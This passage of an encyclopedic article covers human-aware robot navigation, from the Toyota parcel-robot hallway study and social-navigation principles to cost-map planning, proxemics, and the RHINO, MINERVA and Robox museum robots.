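# Human-aware and socially compliant robot planning

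## Robots that share space with people

Human-aware planning is robot planning that considers people's comfort, attention and goals, rather than treating people only as moving obstacles. Most research on it concerns social navigation, which means getting from place to place among people without making their experience worse. The field goes back to the robots that guided museum visitors in the late 1990s. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos et al., 2024) connects its recent growth with delivery robots, assistive robots and self-driving vehicles. A related problem now arises for language-model agents, which act through tools such as a browser or email, because they too carry out one person's task in surroundings that other people share.

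### An encounter in a corridor

The technology company Woven by Toyota has built a parcel robot for the apartment buildings of Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji. The robot is 65 centimetres wide, and a hallway with flats on both sides may be as narrow as 1.6 metres. A resident passing the robot in such a hallway has at most 95 centimetres of space, and less if the robot keeps clear of the wall on its side.

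Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026), in *Look Further*, had 42 company employees walk past a robot in a mock-up hallway while it behaved in four different ways. In the first, it kept a constant speed and swerved only at short range. In the second and third, it stopped or slowed down when a person came within 1.2 metres. In the fourth, it drove down the middle of the hallway until somebody was eight metres away, then moved to the left, the customary side in Japan. All four were ways to avoid a collision, but the walkers preferred the early move to the side, which scored 5.15 out of 7 for safety, 5.49 for smoothness and 5.43 for politeness. Its lead over the other three was statistically significant, except over the robot that stopped on politeness. People got down the hallway no faster with the early move, so walking times alone would not have revealed their preference.

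The preference may be partly due to the extra space. After its early move, the robot travelled 45 centimetres from the wall, compared with 65 in the other three versions, and one participant said, "I have more space for myself". At a blind corner, where the robot could not see anyone from eight metres away, participants had no clear preference.

Whether an encounter with a robot feels like a near miss or a comfortable pass depends partly on what the pedestrian expects. *Conflict Avoidance in Social Navigation* (Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) defines a conflict as a situation where a robot and a person will collide unless at least one of them changes direction or speed. A conflict precedes every collision but need not lead to one, and a person may expect a collision when none is coming. The robot may already have planned a safe path while the pedestrian is still guessing what it will do.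 Another participant in the hallway felt secure when the robot visibly made way, but "when it didn't, I was worried about how it would move".

In *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of cleaning robots at work in a large European airport. They describe robots that can avoid collisions but do not fit smoothly into a public space. Stopping suddenly may prevent a collision, but it can also make people nearby stop, unsure whether to go or wait for the robot to pass. Considerateness means pursuing a task in a way that lets other people pursue their own goals in comfort.

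### A definition and eight principles

Researchers at a 2022 symposium on social navigation disagreed about what made navigation "social". *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino et al., 2025), which grew out of the meeting, defines a socially navigating robot as one that achieves its navigation goals while modifying its behaviour so that "the experience of agents around the robot is not degraded or is even enhanced".

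The first half of the definition excludes a robot that bothers nobody only because it never moves. The second half doesn't specify what the robot should be compared with. Almost any robot in a 1.6-metre hallway makes things slightly worse than an empty corridor would, but it may be no worse than a neighbour carrying a box. Francis and colleagues also give a second wording, in which the robot reaches its goals "while enabling other agents to achieve theirs". The two wordings can lead to different judgements. Measured by walking time, all four behaviours in the Toyota hallway let people reach their goals equally well, so they differ only under the wording about experience.

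Because experience is hard to observe directly, the paper breaks the definition into eight principles.

| Principle | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harm no person, no other robot and nothing in the surroundings | Keeping the wheels off a pedestrian's toes |
| Comfort | Cause no annoyance or stress, which includes respecting personal space | Driving without jitter and without cutting people off |
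| Legibility | Move so that others can infer what the robot is about to do | Showing early on which side it will pass |
| Politeness | Be respectful, in movement and in signals | Saying "excuse me" where a narrow hallway forces the robot close to someone |
| Social competency | Follow the norms for sharing space | Keeping to the side of the corridor that people there keep to |
| Understanding other agents | Predict what others will do and accommodate it | Working out whether two people are talking before driving between them |
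| Proactivity | Take the initiative to prevent or end a deadlock | Inviting a person to enter the lift first |
| Contextual appropriateness | Fit the behaviour to the place, the task and the people | Driving more slowly in a nursery than in an office with the same floor plan |

The goals of human-aware planning overlap, but they can also conflict. A robot that shows early which side it will pass on is more legible, and probably safer and more comfortable to meet. However, a proactive robot may interrupt someone whom a merely polite one would have left alone.

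Social competency depends more on local custom than the other seven do. Chu's *New robot rolls with the rules of pedestrian conduct* (2017) describes a robot from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that keeps to the right and passes on the left, whereas the robot in the Toyota hallway moves left. Neither side is inherently better, and a robot benefits only by matching the people around it. People may not always want robots to copy human manners, however. Naver Labs Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes observations of people using lifts and an online survey about robots doing the same. Respondents often found human-like behaviour intuitive, but they sometimes preferred a clearly machine-like robot and did not always expect it to follow human conventions.

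Francis and colleagues treat the first seven principles as extra objectives for the robot to optimise alongside its task, and the eighth as the thing that sets their weights. In symbols, the robot looks for the behaviour with the lowest total cost

J = J₀ + w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₇J₇

where J₀ is the cost of doing the task badly or late, each of J₁ to J₇ measures how far the robot falls short on one principle, and context fixes the weights w₁ to w₇. Their example is a hospital crash cart, a robot bringing an emergency drug to a doctor. Politeness matters less than arriving. A robot delivering post in the same building, past the same people, should wait for a visitor whom the crash cart should overtake. Task is only one kind of context. The paper also lists culture, the differing abilities and histories of individuals, the shape and use of the space, and whether the people in it are alone, in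 a group or in conversation.

This formulation states the problem neatly but leaves the hard part unsolved. The paper concedes that it is difficult to describe a context precisely enough for a robot to recognise it, so in practice an engineer picks the weights in advance for the setting she expects. A robot can also signal the reasons for its behaviour, which reweighting alone does not provide. Mirsky and colleagues count an agent as social if it takes account of other people's objectives, either by adjusting what it does or by indicating why it has chosen to do something that looks antisocial. A crash cart with a siren would meet this definition because the siren tells people that it is responding to an emergency.

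### The parts of a navigation system

To move through a building, a robot needs several pieces of software running together. The map, usually a grid, records which parts of the building are walls or furniture and which are free floor. Localisation software estimates where the robot is on that map from how far the wheels have turned and what the sensors detect. It corrects the estimate if, for example, the laser readings fit a doorway two metres further on.

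The map records only stationary objects, so the robot needs a separate component to detect people. Shiba and colleagues' robot finds people with four fisheye cameras and measures distances with two laser scanners mounted 30 centimetres above the floor. A small neural network separates the laser points on a person's legs from those on the wall behind. Camera detectors lose people from one frame to the next, so a filter smooths the results over time and estimates the probability that somebody is within eight metres ahead. Full people tracking goes further by following each person's position, speed and direction of travel.

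A global planner then finds a route across the whole map. The common method is a search algorithm called A* (pronounced "A star"). It treats the grid as a network of cells in which each step to a neighbouring cell has a price. For every cell n that it reaches, A* adds the price paid so far, g(n), to an estimate of the price still to pay, h(n), for which straight-line distance is a usual choice:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

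A* search repeatedly extends the route from the cell with the lowest f until it reaches the destination. Here f is the cost of reaching the cell plus h, the estimated cost of the rest of the route. If h never overestimates, the result is the lowest-cost route on the grid, which may not be the shortest. A designer can change the route without changing the algorithm by raising the cost of certain cells. A grid with these costs is called a cost map.

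The local planner works on a much shorter horizon and sets the robot's speed and direction several times a second. One widely used version, the dynamic window approach, considers only the velocities the motors can reach in the next instant. It projects each one forward along a short path, rejects those that would leave no room to brake before an obstacle, and scores the rest on progress, clearance and speed.

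The parcel robot moves too slowly for any local planner to make up for detecting a person late. It travels at 0.4 metres per second and can move sideways at no more than 0.2. If a person approaches at an ordinary 1.4 metres per second, the two close a gap of 1.2 metres in about two thirds of a second, and the robot can shift only 13 centimetres in that time. If it detects the person from eight metres away, it has more than four seconds and can shift nearly 90 centimetres.

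The crudest way for a planner to account for people is to mark the map cells they occupy as blocked. Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues (2023) report in *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* that early systems treated people as obstacles that do not react, which generally avoided collisions but tended to spoil the experience for the people involved.

### Hard constraints and soft costs

A designer can specify how a robot should behave around people using hard constraints, which rule options out, or soft costs, which penalize options but still allow them.

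Suppose a robot can reach a lift by a 10-metre route that brushes past a woman reading a noticeboard, or by a 13-metre route around the lobby. If each metre adds 1 to a route's score and disturbing her adds a penalty of 2, the direct route scores 12 and the robot takes it. If the penalty is 4, the direct route scores 14 and the robot goes around. With this soft penalty, the robot will still pass the woman if a trolley blocks the longer route. With a hard rule never to come within a metre of anyone, it would have no route left and would stop, possibly in a doorway. This failure is common enough in crowds to have a name, the freezing robot problem.

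The early lane change in the Toyota hallway is a soft cost. Shiba and colleagues divided the floor into cells of 5 by 5 centimetres and gave each cell an arrow **v** pointing along the preferred lane. For a step in direction **d**, the A* search adds a weighted charge of

c = 0.5 − 0.5 (**v** · **d**)

With an arrow of full length, the penalty is 0 for moving along the lane, 0.5 for moving straight across it and 1 for moving against it. The penalty has zero weight while the hallway is empty. The weight becomes positive once the filter estimates a high enough probability that somebody is within eight metres, and the route with the lowest total penalty then bends to the left. The robot can still leave the lane to get around a pram.

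Soft costs suit comfort and politeness, which can be reduced a little for a good enough reason. They suit safety less well. Lowering the weight on politeness lets a crash cart cut in front of a visitor, but nobody would want the same adjustment to make the cart more likely to run over her foot. This is a good argument for keeping collisions out of the weighted sum, though not all designers do so. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes a controller whose constraints are the robot's physics and a model of how people move, while its cost function includes human safety, obstacle avoidance and efficiency. A very large penalty on collisions works much like a ban, but other terms in the cost function could in principle outweigh it.

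### The bystander

A bystander is a person whom the robot's actions affect but who did not give it its task. Robotics researchers have studied this role since at least 2003, when Scholtz and Bahrami, in *Human-Robot Interaction*, described a method for evaluating it. A robot can have different roles for different people at the same time. The 2023 version of the paper by Francis and colleagues lists servant, companion and fellow pedestrian among the roles a robot may have. The parcel robot is a servant to the resident who ordered the parcel and a fellow pedestrian to her neighbour.

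The planner can represent the resident's wish exactly, as a destination on the map. The neighbour, who is on his way out to buy groceries, tells the robot nothing, so the planner can at best guess what he wants. The model that Goyal and colleagues use makes the same distinction: the robot has a given destination, while each pedestrian follows a policy unknown to the robot.

Evaluations of robots can easily miss the trouble they cause bystanders. An operator counts completed deliveries, but not the times someone had to flatten themselves against a wall, unless a designer has chosen to penalize this. Brown and colleagues review field studies in which passers-by clear a path for robots and adapt to their movements. In Tallinn, passers-by freed delivery robots that had got stuck in the snow. A robot's success rate can therefore depend partly on people who never agreed to help.

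How much a robot needs to know about a bystander depends on the place. In a hallway, it may not need to know much. Goyal and colleagues argue that pedestrians do not need to know where others are ultimately headed, only how a possible conflict will be resolved. If the same is true of robots, the parcel robot could manage with a good guess about which side the neighbour will take. Robots in an airport seem to need more information, since the cleaning robots in the recordings ran into trouble over where people were going, who was with whom, and what a given spot was for. A parent and child may walk some distance apart and still be together, and a person standing still in front of a counter is probably waiting to be served.

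Experiments seldom fully capture the position of people who encounter a robot without being its customers. Shiba and colleagues introduced participants to the delivery service, then asked them to imagine themselves as residents of the city. The politeness score included whether participants wanted to use the service, which is a question for customers. A visitor to the building who has no parcel coming and has never heard of the robot might answer differently.

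## The first robots in museum crowds

In May 1997, a robot called RHINO spent six days guiding visitors around the Deutsches Museum Bonn. Its builders followed it in 1998 with MINERVA, which gave tours for two weeks at the Smithsonian's National Museum of American History in Washington. Both robots had to reach their exhibits through dense crowds, and some visitors tried to stop them.

Burgard, Cremers and colleagues (1999), in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot*, explain that the museum was harder than the office corridors where the team had previously worked, because people there had cooperated and the sensors could detect the obstacles. In the museum, more than a hundred people at times surrounded RHINO, and visitors left stools in random places, usually close to exhibits. To keep people interested, the robot had to drive at walking speed where it could, up to 80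 centimetres per second, and at that speed it was too heavy to stop or turn on the spot. RHINO no longer runs and is now a museum exhibit itself. Schlachhoff, Dengler and colleagues (2024), in *RHINO-VR Experience*, describe a virtual-reality version that visitors can send around a virtual museum.

### Three reactions to a blocked path

RHINO first had to tell people from the building. It worked out its position by comparing laser and sonar distances with a map, and a row of visitors standing shoulder to shoulder could look like a wall. The team used a filter rather than also tracking every person, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of things tracked and they would have needed a model of how people behave.

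RHINO's estimate of its position was a set of probabilities, one for each place where it might be. The entropy of such a set, written H, measures how uncertain it is. For each distance reading, the filter calculated

ΔH = H(after the reading) − H(before the reading)

A reading from a mapped wall usually reduced the robot's uncertainty about its position or left it unchanged, so the change in uncertainty, ΔH, was zero or negative and the robot used the reading. A reading from a visitor's legs did not fit the map and raised the uncertainty, so the robot ignored it when working out its position. A large positive ΔH therefore suggested a person, even one who was standing still. In one 4.8-hour recording at peak times, people corrupted more than half of all readings, but the average position error stayed below 10 centimetres.

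When somebody stepped in front of RHINO, it reacted in three ways, each on a longer time scale than the one before:

1. The collision avoidance software, which chose a new speed and direction every quarter of a second, slowed the robot down. If the obstacle was not on the map, RHINO sounded its horn.
2. The same software looked for a way around the person in the space close by. Meanwhile, the mapping software began to mark the spot as occupied.
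3. If the person stayed and there was no way around, the changed map produced a new route after a few seconds. RHINO then turned away and took the second-best path.

Its cameras pointed in the direction it was trying to go the whole time.

The third reaction came from the route planner, which divided the museum into cells 15 centimetres wide. It gave each cell a value V, the total cost of reaching the nearest goal from there, by repeating one calculation across the grid:

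V(cell) = the lowest value of V(n) + P(n) among the neighbouring cells n

P(n) is the probability that something occupies cell n. The goal has a value of zero, and the robot drives towards lower values. When a group stood in a passage, P rose in the cells they occupied until a longer route had a lower total cost. This cost map accounted only for the chance of running into something. Driving between two people in conversation added no cost as long as the floor between them was free. A final step kept the path a minimum distance from walls, but the cost did not include a person's comfort.

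CHIPS, a tour guide robot that another team installed in Pittsburgh's Carnegie Museum of Natural History, was designed to wait. It followed a fixed path and usually stood still until the people in front of it had gone. Waiting puts less pressure on whoever is in the way, but it leaves the robot standing in the passage. Burgard and colleagues thought RHINO would often have been stuck for long periods without the ability to choose another route.

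### Hazards the sensors could not see

RHINO and MINERVA used the same collision avoidance method, a version of the dynamic window approach with a hard constraint against any movement that would lead to a collision. Ordinary versions rely on sensors, which were not enough in Bonn. Laser light went through the glass cases, and some exhibits stood on metal plates too low for any sensor to detect. A staircase lay outside the exhibition area. The team entered these hazards on a map by hand, and the software used the map to generate "virtual" distance readings, which it treated like real ones.

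A virtual reading is only as good as the robot's knowledge of where it is. The team dealt with this by making the readings pessimistic. If X is the true distance to the nearest mapped hazard in some direction, the virtual reading was

o* = the largest distance o for which P(X > o) > 0.99

The robot assumed the greatest distance from an obstacle that it was at least 99% sure it had. Suppose it is 90% likely to be two metres from a glass case and 10% likely to be 1.2 metres away. The rule gives a reading of 1.2 metres, because there is only a 90% chance that the glass is any further away. If the chance of the nearer position falls to half a percent, the reading becomes two metres. The robot would therefore keep further from the glass when it was unsure of its position. The rule could fail only if the robot gave its actual position a probability below 1%.

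The same map contained imaginary obstacles along the edge of the exhibition area, so that visitors could not drive RHINO out towards the stairs. People were not on the map, so their safety depended on the real sensors.

In 47 hours of operation and 18.6 kilometres of driving, RHINO had six known collisions, all at low speed and without damage. Only one was due to a software error. In that case, the sonar had failed, the position estimate was off by about 30 centimetres, and the robot touched a metal plate it could not detect. The other five came from hardware failures, usually because the team had not changed the batteries in time, and from hazards the team had left off the map.

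### The horn as a reward

Many visitors tried to make the robot fail. They stood in its way for long periods, tried to force it towards the staircase, or lined up like a wall to make it lose track of its position, but none of these attempts worked. Burgard and colleagues concluded that a robot's safety should not depend on people behaving in any particular way, a lesson that also applies to delivery robots on pavements.

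The horn was meant to clear RHINO's path, but it encouraged people to stand in the way. Many visitors were delighted that the robot had noticed them and repeatedly stepped in front of it to hear the horn. The paper calls the sound a "reward", which visitors missed if they moved aside. The tour program also sounded the horn when RHINO set off for a new exhibit, then played the James Bond theme, so visitors may well have taken the horn as part of the show.

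It is debatable whether this was a failure. RHINO's job included entertainment, and most of the visitors the team interviewed cared more about the robot's interaction with them than about its navigation. According to the museum's director, attendance rose by at least 50%. A child who jumps in front of a tour-guide robot for fun is being entertained, but she also delays the people waiting at the next exhibit. Such delays would be unacceptable for a robot carrying medicine.

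The results don't show how those other people fared. RHINO served 2,400 tour requests and missed six, all but one because of a scheduled battery change, for a success rate of 99.75%. The remaining figures cover distance, speed, collisions and the number of visitors, but not how long people waited for the robot to pass or how often it interrupted a conversation. RHINO's top speed was 80 centimetres per second, but it averaged 36.6, which the team attributed to slowing down for obstacles. In a crowded museum, many of those obstacles must have been people, but the team didn't record how the robot inconvenienced them.

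### MINERVA's moods

MINERVA had a motorised face and four emotional states. These were controlled by a finite state machine, a program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and switches between them in response to particular events. When a visitor blocked its path, the robot first smiled and asked them to move. If they stayed, it became less friendly, and finally it looked angry and demanded to be let through.

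RHINO sounded the same horn however long someone had been standing in its way. MINERVA's mood changed from a smile to a scowl as a blockage continued, which is closer to how a person would respond. The changing moods could also backfire as the horn did, since visitors may keep blocking the robot to see its expression change.

MINERVA also had to draw a crowd before a tour. Its builders used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions, receives a score for each result and comes to favour the actions that score well. The robot made 201 such trials. Drawing a crowd could make it harder for the robot to leave, because people were then standing around it.

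Schulte, Rosenberg and Thrun (1999), in *Spontaneous Short-term Interaction with Mobile Robots in Public Places*, argue that the robot had to interact with people to do its job well. MINERVA's builders also claimed that its moods cleared the path faster, based on what they had seen in the museum rather than on a controlled comparison. The closest thing to a test is a comparison of the two robots' speeds.

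| | RHINO | MINERVA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | Six days | Two weeks |
| Distance | 18.6 km | 44 km |
| Tours | 2,400 requests, many for single exhibits | 620 tours |
| Speed limit with visitors present | 80 cm/s | 70 cm/s |
| Average speed | 36.6 cm/s in the RHINO paper, 33.8 in the team's account of MINERVA | 38.8 cm/s |

MINERVA was 15% faster than RHINO if RHINO averaged 33.8 centimetres per second, but only 6% faster if RHINO averaged 36.6. The summary of the RHINO paper gives a third average speed, 35. A difference of 6% would be small even between two robots in the same building.

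MINERVA's average also includes runs in an empty museum, where there was nobody to persuade and the limit of 70 centimetres per second did not apply. A few hours of such runs could account for the whole difference between MINERVA and RHINO. At 38.8 centimetres per second, 44 kilometres is about 31 hours of driving. If MINERVA averaged 60 centimetres per second in the empty museum for three of those hours, its average among visitors would be only 36.6, the same as RHINO's. With six such hours, it would be 33.8.

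RHINO's average has a similar problem in the opposite direction. During an "Internet night", when the museum was closed and people controlled the robot over the Web, RHINO at first drove at close to its top speed. The Web page showed a new picture only every 15 seconds, so users nearly always saw the robot standing at an exhibit, and some doubted that it was real. The team then lowered its speed limit to 30 centimetres per second. If the average includes these runs, it may understate how fast RHINO moved among visitors. However, MINERVA's speed limit during opening hours was lower than RHINO's, so even matching RHINO's speed in a crowd could have been an achievement.

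Average speed is also a poor measure of how quickly people step aside. RHINO covered 18.6 kilometres in 47 hours, or 11 centimetres per second, so the figure of 36.6 centimetres per second must leave out most of the time it stood still. For some of that time it was explaining exhibits, but it may also have been waiting behind people who would not move, and a good request should shorten that wait. A better test would have switched the moods on and off on alternate tours and timed each blockage. The team also polled 63 people for their impressions of MINERVA, but those impressions cannot show how quickly anybody moved.

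The speeds give the claim little support, but it may still be true. A frowning face is easier to understand than a horn, and the people who made the claim had watched the robot for two weeks. Even a clear result would have shown only that the robot got through sooner, not whether visitors minded being ordered out of the way by a robot that acted angry. If they did mind, the moods would have made the robot more effective but less considerate.

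### Robox and the flow of visitors

Unlike RHINO and MINERVA, Robox, the tour guide at the Swiss national exhibition Expo.02, had to keep people moving towards the exit. *Robots Meet Humans* (Jensen, Tomatis and colleagues, 2005) describes eleven of these robots, which worked at the exhibition for five months in 2002. The organisers had planned for 500 visitors an hour in 315 square metres. With each person staying 15 minutes, there would be 125 people inside at a time, with about 2.5 square metres each before subtracting the space the robots took up.

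The robots influenced the flow of visitors through their choice of exhibits. After each presentation, a robot queried a central computer for free exhibits and chose from those nearer to the exit than the one it had just shown. It then reserved its choice so that two robots would not bring their groups to the same place. At the end of the tour, it said goodbye near the exit to encourage people to leave.

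Staff could also change how much say visitors had, as Jensen, Froidevaux and colleagues, in *Multi-Robot Human-Interation and Visitor Flow Management*, explain. There were four modes:

- With few visitors, the robot waited for somebody to approach and asked what they would like to see.
- With more, it put the question to nobody in particular.
- In a larger crowd, it chose the next exhibit without asking.
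- If there was no room to drive, it stayed at one exhibit and repeated the presentation.

A person had to judge the crowd and set the mode. After the system went into use in July 2002, the second mode was active about 95% of the time and the third about 5%. The robots had not needed the other two modes when the team compiled these figures. Even on days with more than 5,000 visitors, they reached their exhibits in a reasonable time.

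Robox's designers expected people to block it, press its buttons at the wrong moment and hit its bumpers. They saw this partly as a sign that visitors accepted the robot, but it also interrupted the tour. The software therefore paused the presentation, played a short scene to show that the robot had noticed, then carried on. The scene was more informative than RHINO's horn, but it could similarly reward people for blocking the robot. The designers also built a separate safety controller that stopped the motors if the wheels exceeded 60 centimetres per second or a critical part of the system stopped responding.

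In the first two months, an average of 422 people an hour passed through, 84% of the planned maximum. This figure measured the movement of people and not just of robots, but it reflected the organisers' aims rather than the visitors' experience. A visitor who left early because the robots bored him would have improved it. How much the robots' choice of exhibits contributed is also unclear. Daily attendance averaged 4,427 up to the middle of July and 4,576 in the first 17 days of the new system. Jensen and colleagues considered this rise too slight to prove an effect, though they saw that visitors liked being asked where to go next.

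Tour length made no noticeable difference to how long people stayed. The team tried tours of between two and ten exhibits, and the average visit remained about 17 minutes. When one robot said goodbye, people went to find another or stayed with the same one.

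## Human comfort as a cost in the planner

RHINO's cost map penalized the chance of hitting somebody, but not passing uncomfortably close. Later planners penalized both. Their designers used proxemics, the study of the distances people keep from one another, to decide how close was too close.

### Hall's distance zones

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall coined the word "proxemics" in 1963. In *A System for the Notation of Proxemic Behavior* (Hall, 1963), he explains that he began systematic observation when he realised that people from different cultures attached different meanings to the same distance. He divided the space around a person into four zones.

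| Zone | Distance | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 46 cm | Embracing, touching, whispering |
| Personal | 46 cm to 1.2 m | Good friends and family |
| Social | 1.2 to 3.7 m | Acquaintances |
| Public | Over 3.7 m | Speaking to an audience |

The zones depend on whether people are close enough to touch, feel each other's body heat or smell each other, and on how loudly they have to speak. Hall based them mainly on middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States and did not mean them as strict rules. In *The Hidden Dimension*, Hall (1966) argues that Arabs and Americans use different senses to set most of their distances in conversation. On average, people in Romania and Saudi Arabia like strangers to stay more than 120 centimetres away, while people in Argentina and Bulgaria accept less than 90.

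Hall's zones fit robots imperfectly. A robot has no breath or body odour, so some of the signals behind his distances are missing. The zones also describe people interacting with each other, whereas a robot in a corridor usually only needs to get past. They appealed to engineers because they were given in metres, which a planner can use directly.

### Three costs around a person

*A Human Aware Mobile Robot Motion Planner* (Sisbot, Marin-Urias, Alami and Siméon, 2007) describes the best-known planner of this kind. Its main parts had appeared two years earlier in *Navigation in the Presence of Humans*, by Sisbot, Alami and colleagues, which paired a planner built in Toulouse with user trials run by the University of Hertfordshire.

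In the trials, 38 volunteers at a convention sat in a mock living room while a robot brought them a television remote control from the front, the left or the right. Twenty-three preferred the right, nine the left and six the front, and 31 liked the front least. The researchers had expected people to prefer the front, where they could see the robot the whole time. Most people were content with how close the robot came, though seven thought it stopped too far away and two thought it came too close. Those who found it too far away in front had usually stretched out their legs, so the robot's safety system stopped it at their feet.

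The planner divides the floor into a grid and works out three costs for the cells around each person.

The safety cost is highest where the person is and falls with distance, in the bell shape of a Gaussian curve. It reaches zero at about three metres from a seated person and two metres from a standing one, because somebody in a chair can't easily move away. A simple formula with this shape is

C_safety(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²), and zero beyond the range

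where d is the distance to the person and σ sets how quickly the cost falls. If σ is a third of the range, a robot one metre away incurs a cost of 0.61 beside a seated person and 0.32 beside a standing one. Despite its name, this cost is largely about whether people feel safe. Sisbot and colleagues treat physical safety as an absolute requirement, and in some cases the planner may have to rule out a zone around the person altogether.

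The visibility cost reflects how much effort a person needs to keep the robot in view. Cells that the person can see by moving only their eyes have a low cost, those that require a turn of the head have a higher cost, and those behind the person have the highest. The cost becomes negligible after three or four metres. It depends on which way the person's head is facing, so the planner has to update it when they look around.

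Neither cost makes sense for cells hidden behind an obstacle. A robot on the other side of a partition does not feel close to the person, and the person cannot see it by turning their head. The danger is that it will appear suddenly. For these cells, the planner uses a hidden-zone cost, which is high next to the person and falls to zero at about three metres. The planner therefore favours paths on which the robot comes out from behind the partition while it is still some distance from the person.

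Where the person could see the robot, the planner adds the other two costs:

C(x, y) = w₁ C_safety(x, y) + w₂ C_visibility(x, y)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much closeness matters compared with being out of sight. Instead of adding the two costs, a planner could take the larger one, so that a cell directly behind someone would not get a low overall cost just because its distance cost was low.

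An A* search then finds the lowest-cost route over the combined grid. Straight-line distance still works as its estimate of the remaining cost, because comfort costs can only increase the cost of a step. To save time, the planner calculates costs only for the cells that the search reaches.

The Hertfordshire volunteers judged three set approaches, not this planner, which Sisbot and colleagues later illustrated with output from a prototype. The planner's visibility cost fits the trial results poorly, because it is lowest straight ahead of a person, where most volunteers least wanted the robot to come from. The left and right approaches may also have been easy to see, so the trial does not show that visibility is unimportant. But the planner's existing costs do not steer the robot away from a head-on approach, so it would need another cost for direction.

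### The price of a detour

Once each cell has a discomfort cost, a designer must decide how far the robot should travel to avoid it. The total cost of a path is

J = L + wD

where L is its length in metres, D is the discomfort added up along it, and w is the number of metres that one unit of discomfort is worth.

Suppose path A is 10 metres long and has a discomfort of 3 because it passes close behind someone's chair. Path B goes around the table and is 11.5 metres long, with a discomfort of 0.5. If each unit of discomfort counts as w metres of path length, A costs 10 + 3w and B costs 11.5 + 0.5w, so the planner chooses B when w is above 0.6. At w = 0.5, the robot passes behind the chair because A costs 11.5 and B costs 11.75. At w = 0.7, it goes around the table because A costs 12.1 and B costs 11.85.

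Suppose the only way to the goal is a corridor with someone standing by one wall. The person's centre is 30 centimetres from that wall, and the robot's centre must stay at least 30 centimetres from the other. Under the formula for a standing person, a narrower corridor means a higher cost at the point where the best possible path passes closest to the person.

| Corridor width | Greatest possible distance between centres | Safety cost at that distance |
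|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.4 m | 0 |
| 2.0 m | 1.4 m | 0.11 |
| 1.6 m | 1.0 m | 0.32 |
| 1.3 m | 0.7 m | 0.58 |

The robot can pass without any discomfort cost in the widest corridor, but in the narrowest only about 10 centimetres separate the two bodies. Changing w makes no difference in the narrowest corridor because the robot has no other route. The search returns the lowest-cost path, however bad it is, unless the designer also sets a limit on discomfort. The robot then needs a fallback for when no path meets the limit, such as waiting at the end of the corridor or asking to pass.

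A real planner ran into this problem at doorways. Singamaneni, Favier and Alami (2022), in *Watch out! There may be a Human*, extended the idea of hidden zones to people the robot cannot see at all. Their software simulates a laser scan of the building's map, looks for gaps where a wall ends, and assumes that somebody is about to walk out of each one towards the robot. Each imagined person adds a cost of

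V / d for the first half second of the planned path, then (V − at) / d until it reaches zero

where V is a walking speed of 1.3 metres per second, d is the distance to the imagined person, a is how sharply they can slow down and t is the time since the start of the path. The half second is the time people need to react. If the robot is one metre from a corner and a is one metre per second squared, the cost is 1.3 at first, 0.3 after one second and zero after 1.3 seconds, by which time the person would have stopped.

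In a simulated test, the robot lined up with a door earlier and slowed down before going through. But a doorway has a corner on each side, and the costs for the two imagined people pushed the robot back equally, so it stopped in front of the opening and could not enter. Because this planner adjusts a short stretch of path at a time and does not search the whole map, even a soft cost could block the only way through. The fix was to detect narrow passages, switch the cost off there and limit the robot to 0.3 metres per second, using low speed instead of distance as the precaution.

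### Walking people, groups and robot arms

A circular cost distribution suits someone who is standing still. For someone walking, designers commonly stretch it forwards by using a larger σ in front in the formula above, because a robot two metres ahead of a pedestrian is in the way, while one two metres behind usually is not. If σ is 2 metres in front and 0.67 metres behind, the cost two metres away is 0.61 in front and 0.01 behind. The designer can also increase the forward σ with walking speed.

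A group in conversation needs its own cost, in addition to the cost around each person. If two people stand 2.4 metres apart, the safety cost halfway between them is only 0.20 from each, and a planner that gives heavy weight to travel time may send the robot through the gap. To discourage this, the planner can add a cost to the space the speakers share, which researchers on conversation call the o-space. It first has to recognise the conversation, usually from how people stand and which way they face. Missing a conversation is the worse mistake because the robot then drives between the speakers, whereas treating two strangers waiting for a lift as a group only causes a needless detour.

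With so many kinds of cost, a single grid becomes hard to manage. Widely used navigation software therefore keeps separate layers for walls, people and sensed obstacles, then merges them into the map that the planner searches. An engineer can change or switch off the personal-space layer without touching the one that prevents collisions. This is useful for a hospital robot that sometimes runs urgent errands, but the engineer still has to decide whether to add the layers' costs together or use the highest one.

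Planning is harder for robot arms because it must account for the angle of every joint as well as the robot's position on the floor. An arm with seven joints, each with 100 possible angles, has 100 trillion configurations, far too many for a grid search. *Planning human-aware motions using a sampling-based costmap planner* extends the earlier planning work to robots that combine wheels with an arm. Its method explores randomly chosen configurations, using their costs to guide the search, then improves the resulting path locally. The results come from simulation.

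*CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026) measured how a humanoid robot's arm position affects how close people are comfortable letting it come. The robot, 1.18 metres tall, walked towards 41 seated people at 0.4 metres per second with its hands 0, 25, 35 or 45 centimetres in front of its body. Participants clicked a mouse to stop it at the edge of what they found comfortable. They stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away with its arms fully extended than with its arms down.

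When the robot's hands stuck out 45 centimetres, people wanted more room between themselves and its body than when its arms were lowered. But they let its hands come about 10 centimetres nearer than its body had come with the arms lowered. Neither a fixed distance from the body nor one from the nearest part would predict both results.

Gao and colleagues turned the stopping distances into limits that cover a chosen share of people. To keep the chance of being stopped to 20%, the robot had to stay at least 0.88 to 1.47 metres away, depending on the condition. With its arms straight, the robot could not get to a goal 1.10 metres from the person and stay within the limit, but it could walk part of the way, lower its arms and then continue. They calculated this for a straight path and did not test it with people.

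### Does distance predict comfort?

The planners described so far mostly assume that people become less comfortable as a robot gets closer. Two experiments published in 2026 tested this assumption on people walking past a robot.

In *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway 3.2 metres wide. Half met it at 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, and half at 2.8. Each did five trials and rated their comfort from 1 to 5. An operator steered the robot by remote control, though the volunteers believed it was driving itself.

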